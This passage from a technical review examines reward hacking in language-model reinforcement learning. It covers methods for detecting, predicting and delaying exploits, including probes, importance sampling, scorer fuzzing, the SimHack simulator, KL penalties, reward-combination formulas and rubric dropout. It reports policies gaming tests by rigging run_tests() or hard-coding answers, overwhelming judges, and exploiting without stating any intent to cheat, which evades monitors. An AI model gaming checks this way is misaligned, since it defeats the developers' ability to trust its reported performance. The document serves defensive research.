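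A policy with a high PRIME score understands the exploit but may not use it. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking policy to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3% while its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have stayed on even while the policy rarely hacked. The alarm would still have been useful in one respect, because the hack rate passed 25% again within 22 steps of the flawed tests returning, compared with 164 steps the first time.

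The researchers also closed two of the three holes partway through training. The policy switched to whichever hole remained, and its explanations of that hole improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the hole more. This early warning worked because the researchers already had examples for every hole. A policy might understand an exploit that no one else has found, and the score would not change.

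About a third of the exploit explanations that these questions elicited were missing from the policy's own reasoning. The policy's activations (its internal numerical states) showed the three abilities another four to seven steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues took the difference between average activations for high-rated and low-rated answers, then measured activations along that direction. However, they derived these directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. A developer would need directions from an earlier run, and the experiment doesn't test whether they transfer to a new one.

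Removing the directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy outside the flawed environment, which suggests that these states contribute to hacking. The removal also caused more ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't recommend it as a remedy.

A policy may not learn a judge's biases in the same way. It can describe what causes a false pass on a unit test. But its tone might become more confident because training reinforced confident answers, without the policy being able to explain that the judge scores them higher.

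For learned judges, another approach is to examine the reward model's activations instead of the policy's. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find high-scoring responses and a second, the auditor, to use those activations to recognize exploits among them. The training labels mark a response as suspicious when it outscores an answer people preferred but differs from it in a way that doesn't match their preferences. Because the labels depend on people's choices, the auditor would probably miss exploits that also appealed to those people.

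### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

After its unsuccessful reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI asked in a 2026 study whether developers could estimate how often a model would use an exploit before the exploit appeared in ordinary samples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model, on examples of coding exploits. They chose fine-tuning because its learning curve was predictable and it was cheap enough to repeat, but this choice means the study provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

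The method, importance sampling, starts the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, then corrects for how unlikely the model is to write that text itself. For example, if an opening leads to an exploit half the time, but the model would write it only once in a million responses, it adds one in two million to the estimated exploit rate.

The openings have to be ones the model would naturally write, or the correction makes them almost useless. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached, let the copy reason about the same problems, and used the first words of its reasoning as openings. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the model was also far less likely to have written.

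The estimates were still far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in ten thousand. The estimates became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to count directly. We therefore can't conclude from a low estimate that a training run is safe.

The main reason is that early exploits mostly looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at step 44. Openings about cheating therefore missed the most common route to an early exploit. Beigi and colleagues found a similar change in the policy's reasoning about known hacks. At step 40, the policy took 82% of them for correct solutions, but by step 200 it acknowledged that 74% were wrong. A monitor that looks for an intention to cheat may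 therefore miss the period when training first reinforces the exploit.

The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. All six exploits that later exceeded 10% of responses had a higher slope over the first few checkpoints than any of the ten cases that did not. But eight of those ten cases came from a control model that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly involved telling two kinds of training apart. The exploits were also known in advance. EleutherAI considers the method promising but wants to see it work in real reinforcement learning runs.

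### Testing the scorer before training

Developers can look for flaws in the scorer before the policy can exploit them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray alters answers in known ways, for example by adding a contradictory result or using the wrong tool name, and compares the verdicts of a lax checker and a strict one. Any answer that only the lax checker accepts is a candidate exploit.

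Ray planted bugs in three kinds of rule-based checker. These lax checkers accepted 83% of wrong math answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray designed both the bugs and the tests, so these rates mainly confirm that the procedure works. In math, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120.

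Tests on existing tools show how an audit can be misread. Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so a developer might reasonably consider them correct. Another tool, jsonschema, couldn't parse any of the 80 bad tool calls it was given and rejected them all. Its perfect score therefore doesn't measure how it would handle bad calls in a format it could read.

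Simple search programs found an exploit within four attempts in every trial against the lax math and tool-call checkers. But they chose from a fixed list of answers that included exploits, and Ray didn't train a language model. The exposure experiments showed that a policy may never produce the answers that a checker wrongly accepts. *SimHack* adds that even the starting policy's hack rate isn't enough to predict when hacking will begin, because the training settings also matter.

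Larger audits use language models to attack the scorer, which can produce many false alarms. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a model to write wrong programs that would pass the tests of software-repair tasks. When the model wasn't given the official fix, 28 of its 91 apparent exploits turned out to be that fix, so the audit had flagged correct solutions as hacks. Giving the model the fix to avoid cut this share from 31% to 4%.

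Such audits find real problems. In one set of training examples, 19.4% of 873 solutions passed their tests but behaved differently from the official fix in a situation the task described. In single attempts at an attack, 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software-repair tasks, proved exploitable, but only 2 of 62 did from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks.

Developers can test a model judge in a similar way if they know which changes should affect its verdict. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, took correct sequences of actions and altered them, some harmlessly and others in ways that made them wrong. It then checked whether its scorer, which includes a language-model judge, accepted the first kind and rejected the second. But one of the scorer's flaws came to light only when an early version was used for reinforcement learning. On search tasks,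 the agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the judge and earned false passes. Adding a general check of the output's style stopped this.

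## Do the order of tasks and the training settings change the onset?

Audits rarely find every flaw in a scorer, but developers can still influence how soon a policy exploits the remaining flaws by choosing the order of the problems, the number of responses to each one, and how much an update can change the policy. The largest test of these choices is *SimHack*, for which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva collected 325 training runs and built a simulator to predict when hacking would take over.

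### Two loopholes in 325 runs

The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. The reward came from tests rather than a model judge. In 305 runs, the policy could replace the real tests by writing its own run_tests() function, the same loophole that Wong and colleagues used. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code. Any program that passed those examples earned full reward, so the policy could hard-code the expected answers.

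Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. When the policy can replace the tests, they count even a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function, such as one that passes a program that always returns zero. Some runs may therefore reach onset while the policy still solves many problems. Deng and colleagues count a program as hard-coded only if it passes every example and fails all the other tests.

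### A simulator of training

For each training problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or neither. These start at rates measured in the untrained policy, and the simulator doesn't represent the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws responses to the scheduled problems from these probabilities, calculates their advantages, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem.

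These adjustments simulate the effect of shared weights. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others, and reinforcing a correct solution can make it less likely. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these effects from real runs. Estimating a separate effect for every pair among nearly 1,000 problems would take too much data, so they gave each problem two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it has and one for the influence it receives. The effect of problem A on problem B depends on how well A's first list matches B's second. Because the draws are random, each simulation ends differently, and running 100 of them gives a range of likely onsets.

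For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order of problems. They then used it to predict onsets for the larger model under eight training recipes, which differed in problem order, responses per problem or learning rate. They compared these predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

| Prediction based on | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
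|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions put the recipes in exactly the right order. For the comparison with real runs, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used one half to predict the other.

The simulator's advantage comes partly from how much runs of the same recipe vary. The median of five runs is noisy, while 100 simulations average out most of the randomness. With enough real runs, the direct method should be more accurate, because running more simulations doesn't correct the simulator's errors. The two methods were already nearly equal at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset.

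One of the eight recipes makes both methods look more accurate than they are. It had a lower learning rate than the others, and both methods predicted its median onset with zero error. This would happen if none of its runs reached onset, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

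Simulation saves computing time when developers compare many recipes. The ten small runs together took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. But the simulator needs starting rates for every problem. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each, or about a million in all, roughly as many as 20 typical training runs produce. Developers must also know the exploit in advance, because the simulator learns from labeled hacks.

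### More responses per problem

Hacking began earlier when the policy wrote more responses to each problem. Deng and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 responses per problem, and they reason that a rare exploit is more likely to appear in a larger sample. If 0.1% of responses contain the exploit and each step covers 16 problems, 23% of steps include at least one exploit with 16 responses per problem, compared with 64% of steps with 64 responses per problem.

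But a step with 64 responses per problem uses four times as many responses as a step with 16. If a run with 64 reached onset in a quarter of the steps, it would have needed the same total number of responses. The result therefore fits the exposure formula, which includes the number of responses per step, but it doesn't establish that larger groups lead to more hacking when the total number of responses is the same.

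### Easy problems first

Many developers start training on easy problems and move on to harder ones. In the *SimHack* runs, hacking emerged sooner with this order than with many alternatives, possibly because few correct responses compete with the hacks once training reaches the hard problems.

Wong and colleagues found that easier datasets made hacking rarer and later, which seems to conflict with this result. But those datasets contained fewer hard problems, so correct solutions were more common throughout training. Putting easy problems first keeps the same number of hard problems and moves them to the end.

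The explanation is plausible but untested, and it can't be complete. A hack's advantage on a problem depends on how often the policy solves that problem. If nothing else changed during training, the total reinforcement of the hack over one full pass would be the same in any order. Order can matter only because the policy changes during the pass. For example, a hack that becomes common during a long stretch of hard problems may be too common for later easy problems to remove. The learning rate also fell during each run, which should have weakened the updates from hard problems at the end.

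Four of the seven alternative orders were chosen because the simulator predicted a late onset for them, which makes the comparison weaker than it sounds.

### Orders chosen by simulation

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen problem orders, then trained real models with four of the most promising. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later with these four than with four ordinary orders, or after nearly twice as many training steps. Before onset, the selected orders also produced 4.7% more solutions that were both honest and correct, in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

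The four ordinary orders were random, easy problems first, the problems most prone to hacking first, and those same problems last. Some of these may be unusually bad, so the gain over the random order alone could be smaller. The experiment is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't give other developers a rule for choosing one, because Deng and colleagues describe the selected orders only as manual designs meant to delay hacking.

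The simulator can also identify individual problems from which hacking spreads. In the runs with visible examples, many wrong programs at first passed the examples by accident and few were hard-coded, but hard-coding eventually became dominant. The problem with the strongest estimated influence on hacking in other problems is to count the ways to color a grid. In a sample response, the policy listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others. Deng and colleagues suggest inspecting such problems before training, but report no separate results for runs without them.

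### What the initial hack rate can predict

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more often before training can still take longer to reach onset. But in the judge experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exposure, which depends on how often the policy produces an exploit at the start, predicted the first exploit well.

These findings are compatible because one compares flaws within a run and the other compares training recipes. Flaws in the same run share a policy, a learning rate, a batch size and a set of problems, so differences in exposure have a clear effect. Recipes can differ in all of these. The eight recipes in the main *SimHack* test started with the same model and problems, so their initial hack rates were identical and couldn't be used to rank them. Developers can therefore use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first, but they need simulations or trial runs to choose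 between recipes.

### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. In the *SimHack* recipe with zero prediction error, it was less than half the usual value, which may have postponed hacking beyond the end of training. However, smaller updates also slow honest learning, and a policy that has learned less of everything isn't much of an improvement.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the learning rate can change the outcome of training, not only its speed. In their multiplication experiments, a rule-based checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem. When that answer was the same for all 64 problems, it eventually made up 16% of accepted responses on average. Tripling the learning rate raised this to about 73%, and the share grew in all ten runs. The checker's reward was almost equally high at both settings, so a developer who chose the learning rate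 by reward could have picked either.

The learning rate also mattered when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. Training made these answers rarer in every run at the three lowest learning rates but more common in every run at the two highest. This shift still occurred when each problem had separate parameters, so shared weights were not the cause. The policy was a tiny transformer, and the same thresholds won't apply to a language model, but the result is a reason to test several learning rates against a trusted check before choosing the fastest one.

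### The KL penalty

A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of weight β gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β).

Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio. Suppose 20% of responses are correct at the start, 5% use a trick that always passes, and every pass earns one point. With β = 0.3, these shares rise to 72% and 18%. The trick becomes more common, but correct responses are still four times as common as the trick.

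Whether the penalty helps depends on what training would have done without it. In the multiplication experiments, ordinary training nearly eliminated wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one problem. A penalty of 0.3 preserved them, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. On a task where such wrong answers would have replaced the correct ones, preserving the original ratio of correct to wrong answers would be an improvement.

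The formula works differently for an exploit that earns extra reward. If it starts in a small share p of responses, it ends up in most of them when the extra reward exceeds roughly β × log(1/p). For an exploit that starts at 0.1%, the required extra reward is 0.007 when β is 0.001, 0.07 when β is 0.01, and 0.7 when β is 0.1. These numbers are approximate because GRPO usually rescales rewards before applying the penalty, but they suggest that a weak penalty will stop only exploits that earn very little extra reward.

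The *SimHack* runs used a penalty of 0.001 by default and 0.01 in some cases, but Deng and colleagues report no comparison of the two. Experiments with model judges have produced conflicting results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used five penalty weights, from 0 to 0.1, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. According to a stronger judge, all five policies hacked to a similar degree.

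In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, a KL penalty prevented most of the reward hacking. A small Qwen judge scored answers to grade-school math problems from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy learned to raise its scores with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization, which favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward, also prevented most of the hacking, and it led to better final accuracy.

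The kind of exploit might explain the disagreement. A model rarely writes strings of brackets and invented tags on its own, so the penalty for them is large. A confident tone or a familiar structure is already common, so a policy can adopt it everywhere with little penalty. No experiment has tested this explanation by applying the same penalty to both kinds of exploit.

With learned reward models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to its starting point but limited exploration. The penalty discourages every change equally, including changes that improve the summaries.

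### Filters that drop solved and unsolved problems

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps groups with equal rewards out of its batches. It drops problems that the policy solved in every attempt or in none, and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a math competition from 42 to 50.

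The score used for filtering varies between training programs. *DAPO* filters by whether the answers are correct and adds a length penalty to the reward separately. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* instead keeps every group in which the rewards differ. The training library nano-verl lets developers filter by accuracy or by one of several versions of the reward, according to its documentation page *Recipe*.

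No published experiment seems to have compared how these choices affect hacking, but the advantage formula predicts a difference. The following example is derived from that formula, not measured. It uses the earlier group of eight responses, in which all eight pass and one earns a bonus worth a tenth of the total reward, here for the word "silver".

| Filter | What happens to the group | Advantages |
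|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | dropped, because all eight answers are correct | none |
| Total reward | kept, because the rewards differ | "silver" response +2.65; others −0.38 |

If the filter uses total reward, the policy learns only to write "silver" from this problem. Such groups can make up most of a batch. Suppose the policy always solves 90 of 100 problems, gets mixed results on the other ten, and includes the word in 5% of its responses. In about 30 of the 90 solved groups, only some responses will contain the word. A filter on total reward keeps these 30 groups and the ten with mixed results, so in three quarters of the batch the policy learns only from the side reward. A filter on accuracy keeps only the ten, where the side reward has much less influence.

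The filter should therefore use the main reward alone. But this also removes the effect of side rewards that developers want. With *DAPO*'s filter, for instance, the length penalty can't shorten answers to problems that the policy always solves. The approach also requires a separate main reward. If a single judge score mixes quality with a bias toward flattery, a filter can't separate the two.

Filtering by a judge's verdicts doesn't protect against false passes either. If the policy can't solve a problem, the filter drops it if the judge fails every response, but keeps it if the judge wrongly passes one. Training then uses such a problem only when there is a false pass to reinforce. Developers could avoid this by using a more reliable scorer to check beforehand which problems the policy can sometimes solve.

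Some developers prefer to keep training on solved problems because good new ones are expensive to create. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3 models only on math problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. One remedy was to add a second score from a reward model or a judge, but the main reward then does not counteract the biases in that score.

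Accuracy depended heavily on which score Yang and colleagues added. With ordinary GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7 on eight benchmarks. Adding a reward model's score raised this to 40.2, but adding a judge's score for varied reasoning lowered it to 35.1, slightly below the untrained model's 35.8. Having the policy write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group worked best, at 41.2. The wrong solutions bring back differences in the main reward, so they should also reduce the influence of a stray bonus, but the study did not test this because it measured only accuracy, not hacking.

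### Difficulty that adapts to the policy

Problems become easier as the policy improves, so some trainers adjust the difficulty during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving from medium problems to somewhat harder ones improved performance, while moving on to even harder ones reduced it. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), a scheduler that responded to training results improved average accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Both studies measured performance, but no study of adaptive difficulty appears to have measured hacking as well.

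*Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) comes close to testing whether the order of training matters. It trains a model in stages, and human experts looked for correct answers with faulty reasoning, which the paper counts as reward hacking. The trained model gave such answers less often than two other reasoning models, by an average of 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. But the other models also differed in ways besides the order of training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the stages caused the difference.

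Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, varied the scoring criteria instead of the problems. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. When they used one criterion throughout, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. The schedule didn't adapt to the policy.

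The table shows how often an outside judge preferred the trained model's stories to those of the untrained model.

| Criteria | Judge scores each story separately | Judge compares pairs of stories |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing pairs, and adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with these comparisons. On medical questions, adding criteria gradually helped even with separate scores, improving results by 13.4% compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The order of the criteria seemed to matter little, since win rates on stories ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% across three random orders. Adding a KL penalty cut the win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, which erased nearly all the improvement. Motwani and colleagues found less repetition and more varied writing with their method than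 with a fixed rubric, but they didn't measure when hacking began.

A scheduler that adapts to the training score could even encourage hacking. Suppose the policy never solves a problem honestly but fools the judge in half its attempts. The problem then appears to be of medium difficulty, so the scheduler selects it more often. Once the exploit works nearly every time, the problem appears too easy, and the scheduler moves on to harder ones, where honest solutions are rarer. To avoid this, the scheduler would need to estimate difficulty with a check that the policy hasn't learned to fool.

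## Which reward designs weaken the incentive to hack?

Changing the order of problems can delay hacking, but the exploit still earns as much reward as before. Developers can instead change the reward by combining its parts differently, attaching conditions to side rewards, or varying the criteria a judge checks.

### Three ways to combine rewards

Suppose a policy gets one reward for answering math questions correctly and another for answering briefly. Ordinary GRPO adds the two rewards and computes one advantage from the sum. Three methods from 2026 replace this step. In their formulas, A₁ and A₂ are a response's advantages computed from each reward alone, σ₁ and σ₂ are the rewards' standard deviations within the group, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that developers choose.

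Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute each advantage separately and then add them:

GDPO advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

They then rescale the results across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Apart from the weights and this rescaling, the method is the same as MO-GRPO.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more influence to rewards that vary more within the group:

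DVAO advantage = (w₁σ₁A₁ + w₂σ₂A₂) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, discount rewards that are already close to their maximum. They call the method SA-MRPO:

SA-MRPO advantage = w₁(1 − s₁)^γ A₁ + w₂(1 − s₂)^γ A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the average rewards over the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ = 0, the method reduces to GDPO.

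The table shows the results of all four formulas for the same four responses, with equal weights, γ = 1, and batch averages assumed equal to this group's. It omits the final rescaling, which does not change the signs or the order.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | DVAO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.73 | +1.58 | +0.80 | +0.64 |
| Correct but too long | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
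| Wrong but short (two responses) | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.36 |

GRPO scores a correct long answer the same as a wrong short one, because each earns one point. GDPO ranks the correct long answer last, because it heavily penalizes the only response that misses a reward, here the one for length. SA-MRPO reverses this order by giving length half as much weight as correctness, since the length reward averages 0.75 and the correctness reward only 0.5. The correct long answer's advantage becomes positive once γ exceeds about 0.79.

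Every DVAO advantage in the table is 0.46 times the GRPO advantage. The two methods always differ by a constant factor within a group, because multiplying A₁ by σ₁ undoes the division by the standard deviation. This makes the numerator of the DVAO formula the total reward minus its group average, as in GRPO. DVAO only gives less influence to groups in which the rewards conflict, and never changes which responses training reinforces within a group.

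### The methods in practice

The main math experiments combined a rule-based reward for correct answers with a reward for short responses. The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Summed rewards" means ordinary GRPO applied to the total reward.

| Study and model | Untrained | Summed rewards | GDPO | DVAO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 | – | – |
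| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 | 42.2 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 33.3 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 47.5 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 49.9 |

The rows use different benchmarks and length limits, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful, and even those conflict. DVAO beat GDPO by about 30 points in the study that introduced DVAO, but trailed it by almost three in the study that introduced SA-MRPO. In the SA-MRPO study, the run with summed rewards also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so its low score isn't a fair measure of GRPO.

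GDPO's collapse in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues looks like reward hacking. At least 97% of the answers stayed within the length limit, while accuracy fell to about half that of the untrained model or less. Training apparently increased the easy length reward at the expense of the harder accuracy reward. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version. Under both GRPO and GDPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but began to fall again after 400 steps with GRPO.

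The results agree better on tool use, where the rewards were for correct calls and the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and correct formatting of 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave an accuracy of 29.3%, but the model never learned the format. In tests by Jiang and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter model, DVAO had an accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 52.7% for GDPO.

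SA-MRPO lets developers choose between brevity and correctness. Over three runs per setting, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. With γ at 0.75, it was the only trained method in the table's last row to beat the untrained model, and it used 856 tokens per answer instead of 2,212. In separate tests with one run per setting, it was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons.

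### What these formulas would do with an exploit

All three methods assume that developers want every reward they combine. The effects described here follow from the formulas if the trainer handles an unwanted bonus as a separate reward. The experiments above did not test these effects.

Like MO-GRPO, GDPO tends to enlarge a rare bonus, and the effect grows with group size. When only one response in a group earns the bonus, its advantage is 3.0 higher than the others' in a group of eight and 8.1 higher in a group of 64.

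Weights can offset this because GDPO applies them after the normalization. With weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for the bonus, the only response in a group of eight to earn the bonus gets an advantage 0.3 higher than the rest, compared with 1.8 for passing the task when half the group passes. The weights help even when every response in a group passes. In that case, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight, so a tiny bonus creates as large a gap in advantage as a full-weight reward would, whereas GDPO keeps the gap small as long as other groups in the batch have mixed results.

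The protection disappears if every response in the batch solves the task, or none does. Suppose a batch has 16 groups, and rewards differ in only one of them, where one response earns the bonus. Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that the final rescaling multiplies this group's advantages by 4, the square root of the number of groups. The bonus response's advantage rises from +2.65 to +10.6, whatever weight the developers gave the bonus.

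DVAO favors the same rewards as GRPO within each group. A reward that varies more than the others still dominates, as readability did in the translation experiments. When the task reward is saturated and only a bonus still varies, that bonus still gets its full advantage.

SA-MRPO creates a different problem because it is meant to shift effort to objectives with room for improvement, and a bonus that almost no responses earn seems to have the most room. Suppose 95% of responses earn the main reward and 1% earn the bonus. With γ = 1, the main reward keeps 5% of its weight and the bonus keeps 99%. The bonus loses weight only as the exploit spreads.

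An objective that the policy can't reach also keeps its full weight. This is harmless while no response earns the reward, because every advantage for that objective is zero. But if one response wrongly earns the reward, training reinforces it at full weight, while objectives on which the policy is making legitimate progress get less weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a reward and its maximum may differ from the improvement that is possible.

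They also tested an unreliable length reward. They set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, chosen by a hash (a calculation that turns each text into an effectively random number). The table shows the change in correctness, in percentage points, compared with clean runs.

| Method | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| DVAO | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
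| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | +0.1 | −2.1 |

Clean training had improved correctness by 10 to 12 points, so at 30% corruption DVAO lost nearly all of its gain. This may be because random zeros make the length reward vary more, which increases its weight under DVAO. The zeros also make the length reward look less saturated, so SA-MRPO should be vulnerable too, but it lost much less. Each corrupted result comes from a single run. The test measures resistance to noise, not to hacking, because the policy cannot learn which texts the hash will select. A judge that consistently favors one phrase would be a harder test.

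### Paying a side reward only when the task is passed

Changing reward weights doesn't always change a policy's priorities. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers that were too long barely changed, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. They therefore tried gating, in which a side reward counts only if the response also passes the main task. In their experiment, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

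The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is a difficult high school math competition and one of the five benchmarks in the average.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with gating | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO with gating | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

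Gating prevented the large early drop in correctness, because a short wrong answer no longer earned any reward. It also made the weights work as intended, so lowering the length weight steadily allowed more long answers. With GRPO, however, accuracy improved on AIME but fell slightly elsewhere, and the average stayed the same. The experiment shows that gating can protect a task from a competing side reward. Rules computed both rewards, so the experiment doesn't test a flawed judge.

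The effect on an unwanted bonus follows from the earlier example, in which one response in a group of eight earns a bonus worth a tenth of the total reward.

| Group of eight | Bonus response's advantage without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | +2.65 | 0 |
| Half pass, and the bonus response fails | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Half pass, including the bonus response | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| All pass | +2.65 | +2.65 |

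Gating removes the incentive to hack on tasks that the policy can't do. It would probably have stopped "silver" from spreading on Prime Intellect's nearly impossible writing task, but not on the trivial ones, where almost every response passed. Developers can gate a reward only if they compute it separately, so gating can't remove a bias within a single judge's score.

Gating side rewards on the judge's verdict can strengthen the incentive to fool the judge, because a false pass then earns the side rewards too. Suppose the task is worth 0.6 and two side rewards are worth 0.2 each. A failing response that qualifies for both side rewards gains 0.6 by fooling the judge without gating, but 1.0 with it.

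Developers can block some false passes by counting the judge's reward only if the response also passes a simple separate check. Rahman and colleagues did this when their policy learned to append an easy solved problem to its answers. They accepted only responses with a single answer section and nothing after it, which stopped the exploit. Such a check works only against exploits it can detect.

### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

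A rubric normally rewards the same criteria throughout training. If one of them is "well-organized" and the judge accepts any bulleted summary, the policy can learn to add such a summary to every answer. *Rubric Dropout* makes this tactic less reliable by randomly removing a share of the criteria at each training step. At least three criteria always remain, and the judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same ones so that their scores are comparable.

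In the paper, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. They tested the models on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

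The next table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model between steps 400 and 600. "Wrong credit" is the share of all criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical score | Medical wrong credit | Science score | Science wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
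| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout hardly affected the best score in each run, but it slowed the decline afterward. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. The gap persisted when these runs continued for two full passes through the data. Removing 60% of the criteria left the final medical score slightly below that of the run without dropout.

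Dropout changes how consistently training reinforces each behavior, but the exploit is still rewarded on average. The paper shows that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, randomly dropping criteria shrinks every response's average advantage by the same proportion. Suppose the responses in a group differ only in whether they satisfy "well-organized". If training drops that criterion half the time, half of the updates do not reinforce bulleted summaries. A response that is better on ten different criteria would still have an advantage at nearly every step. The paper offers this kind of reasoning as an intuition, not an established explanation.

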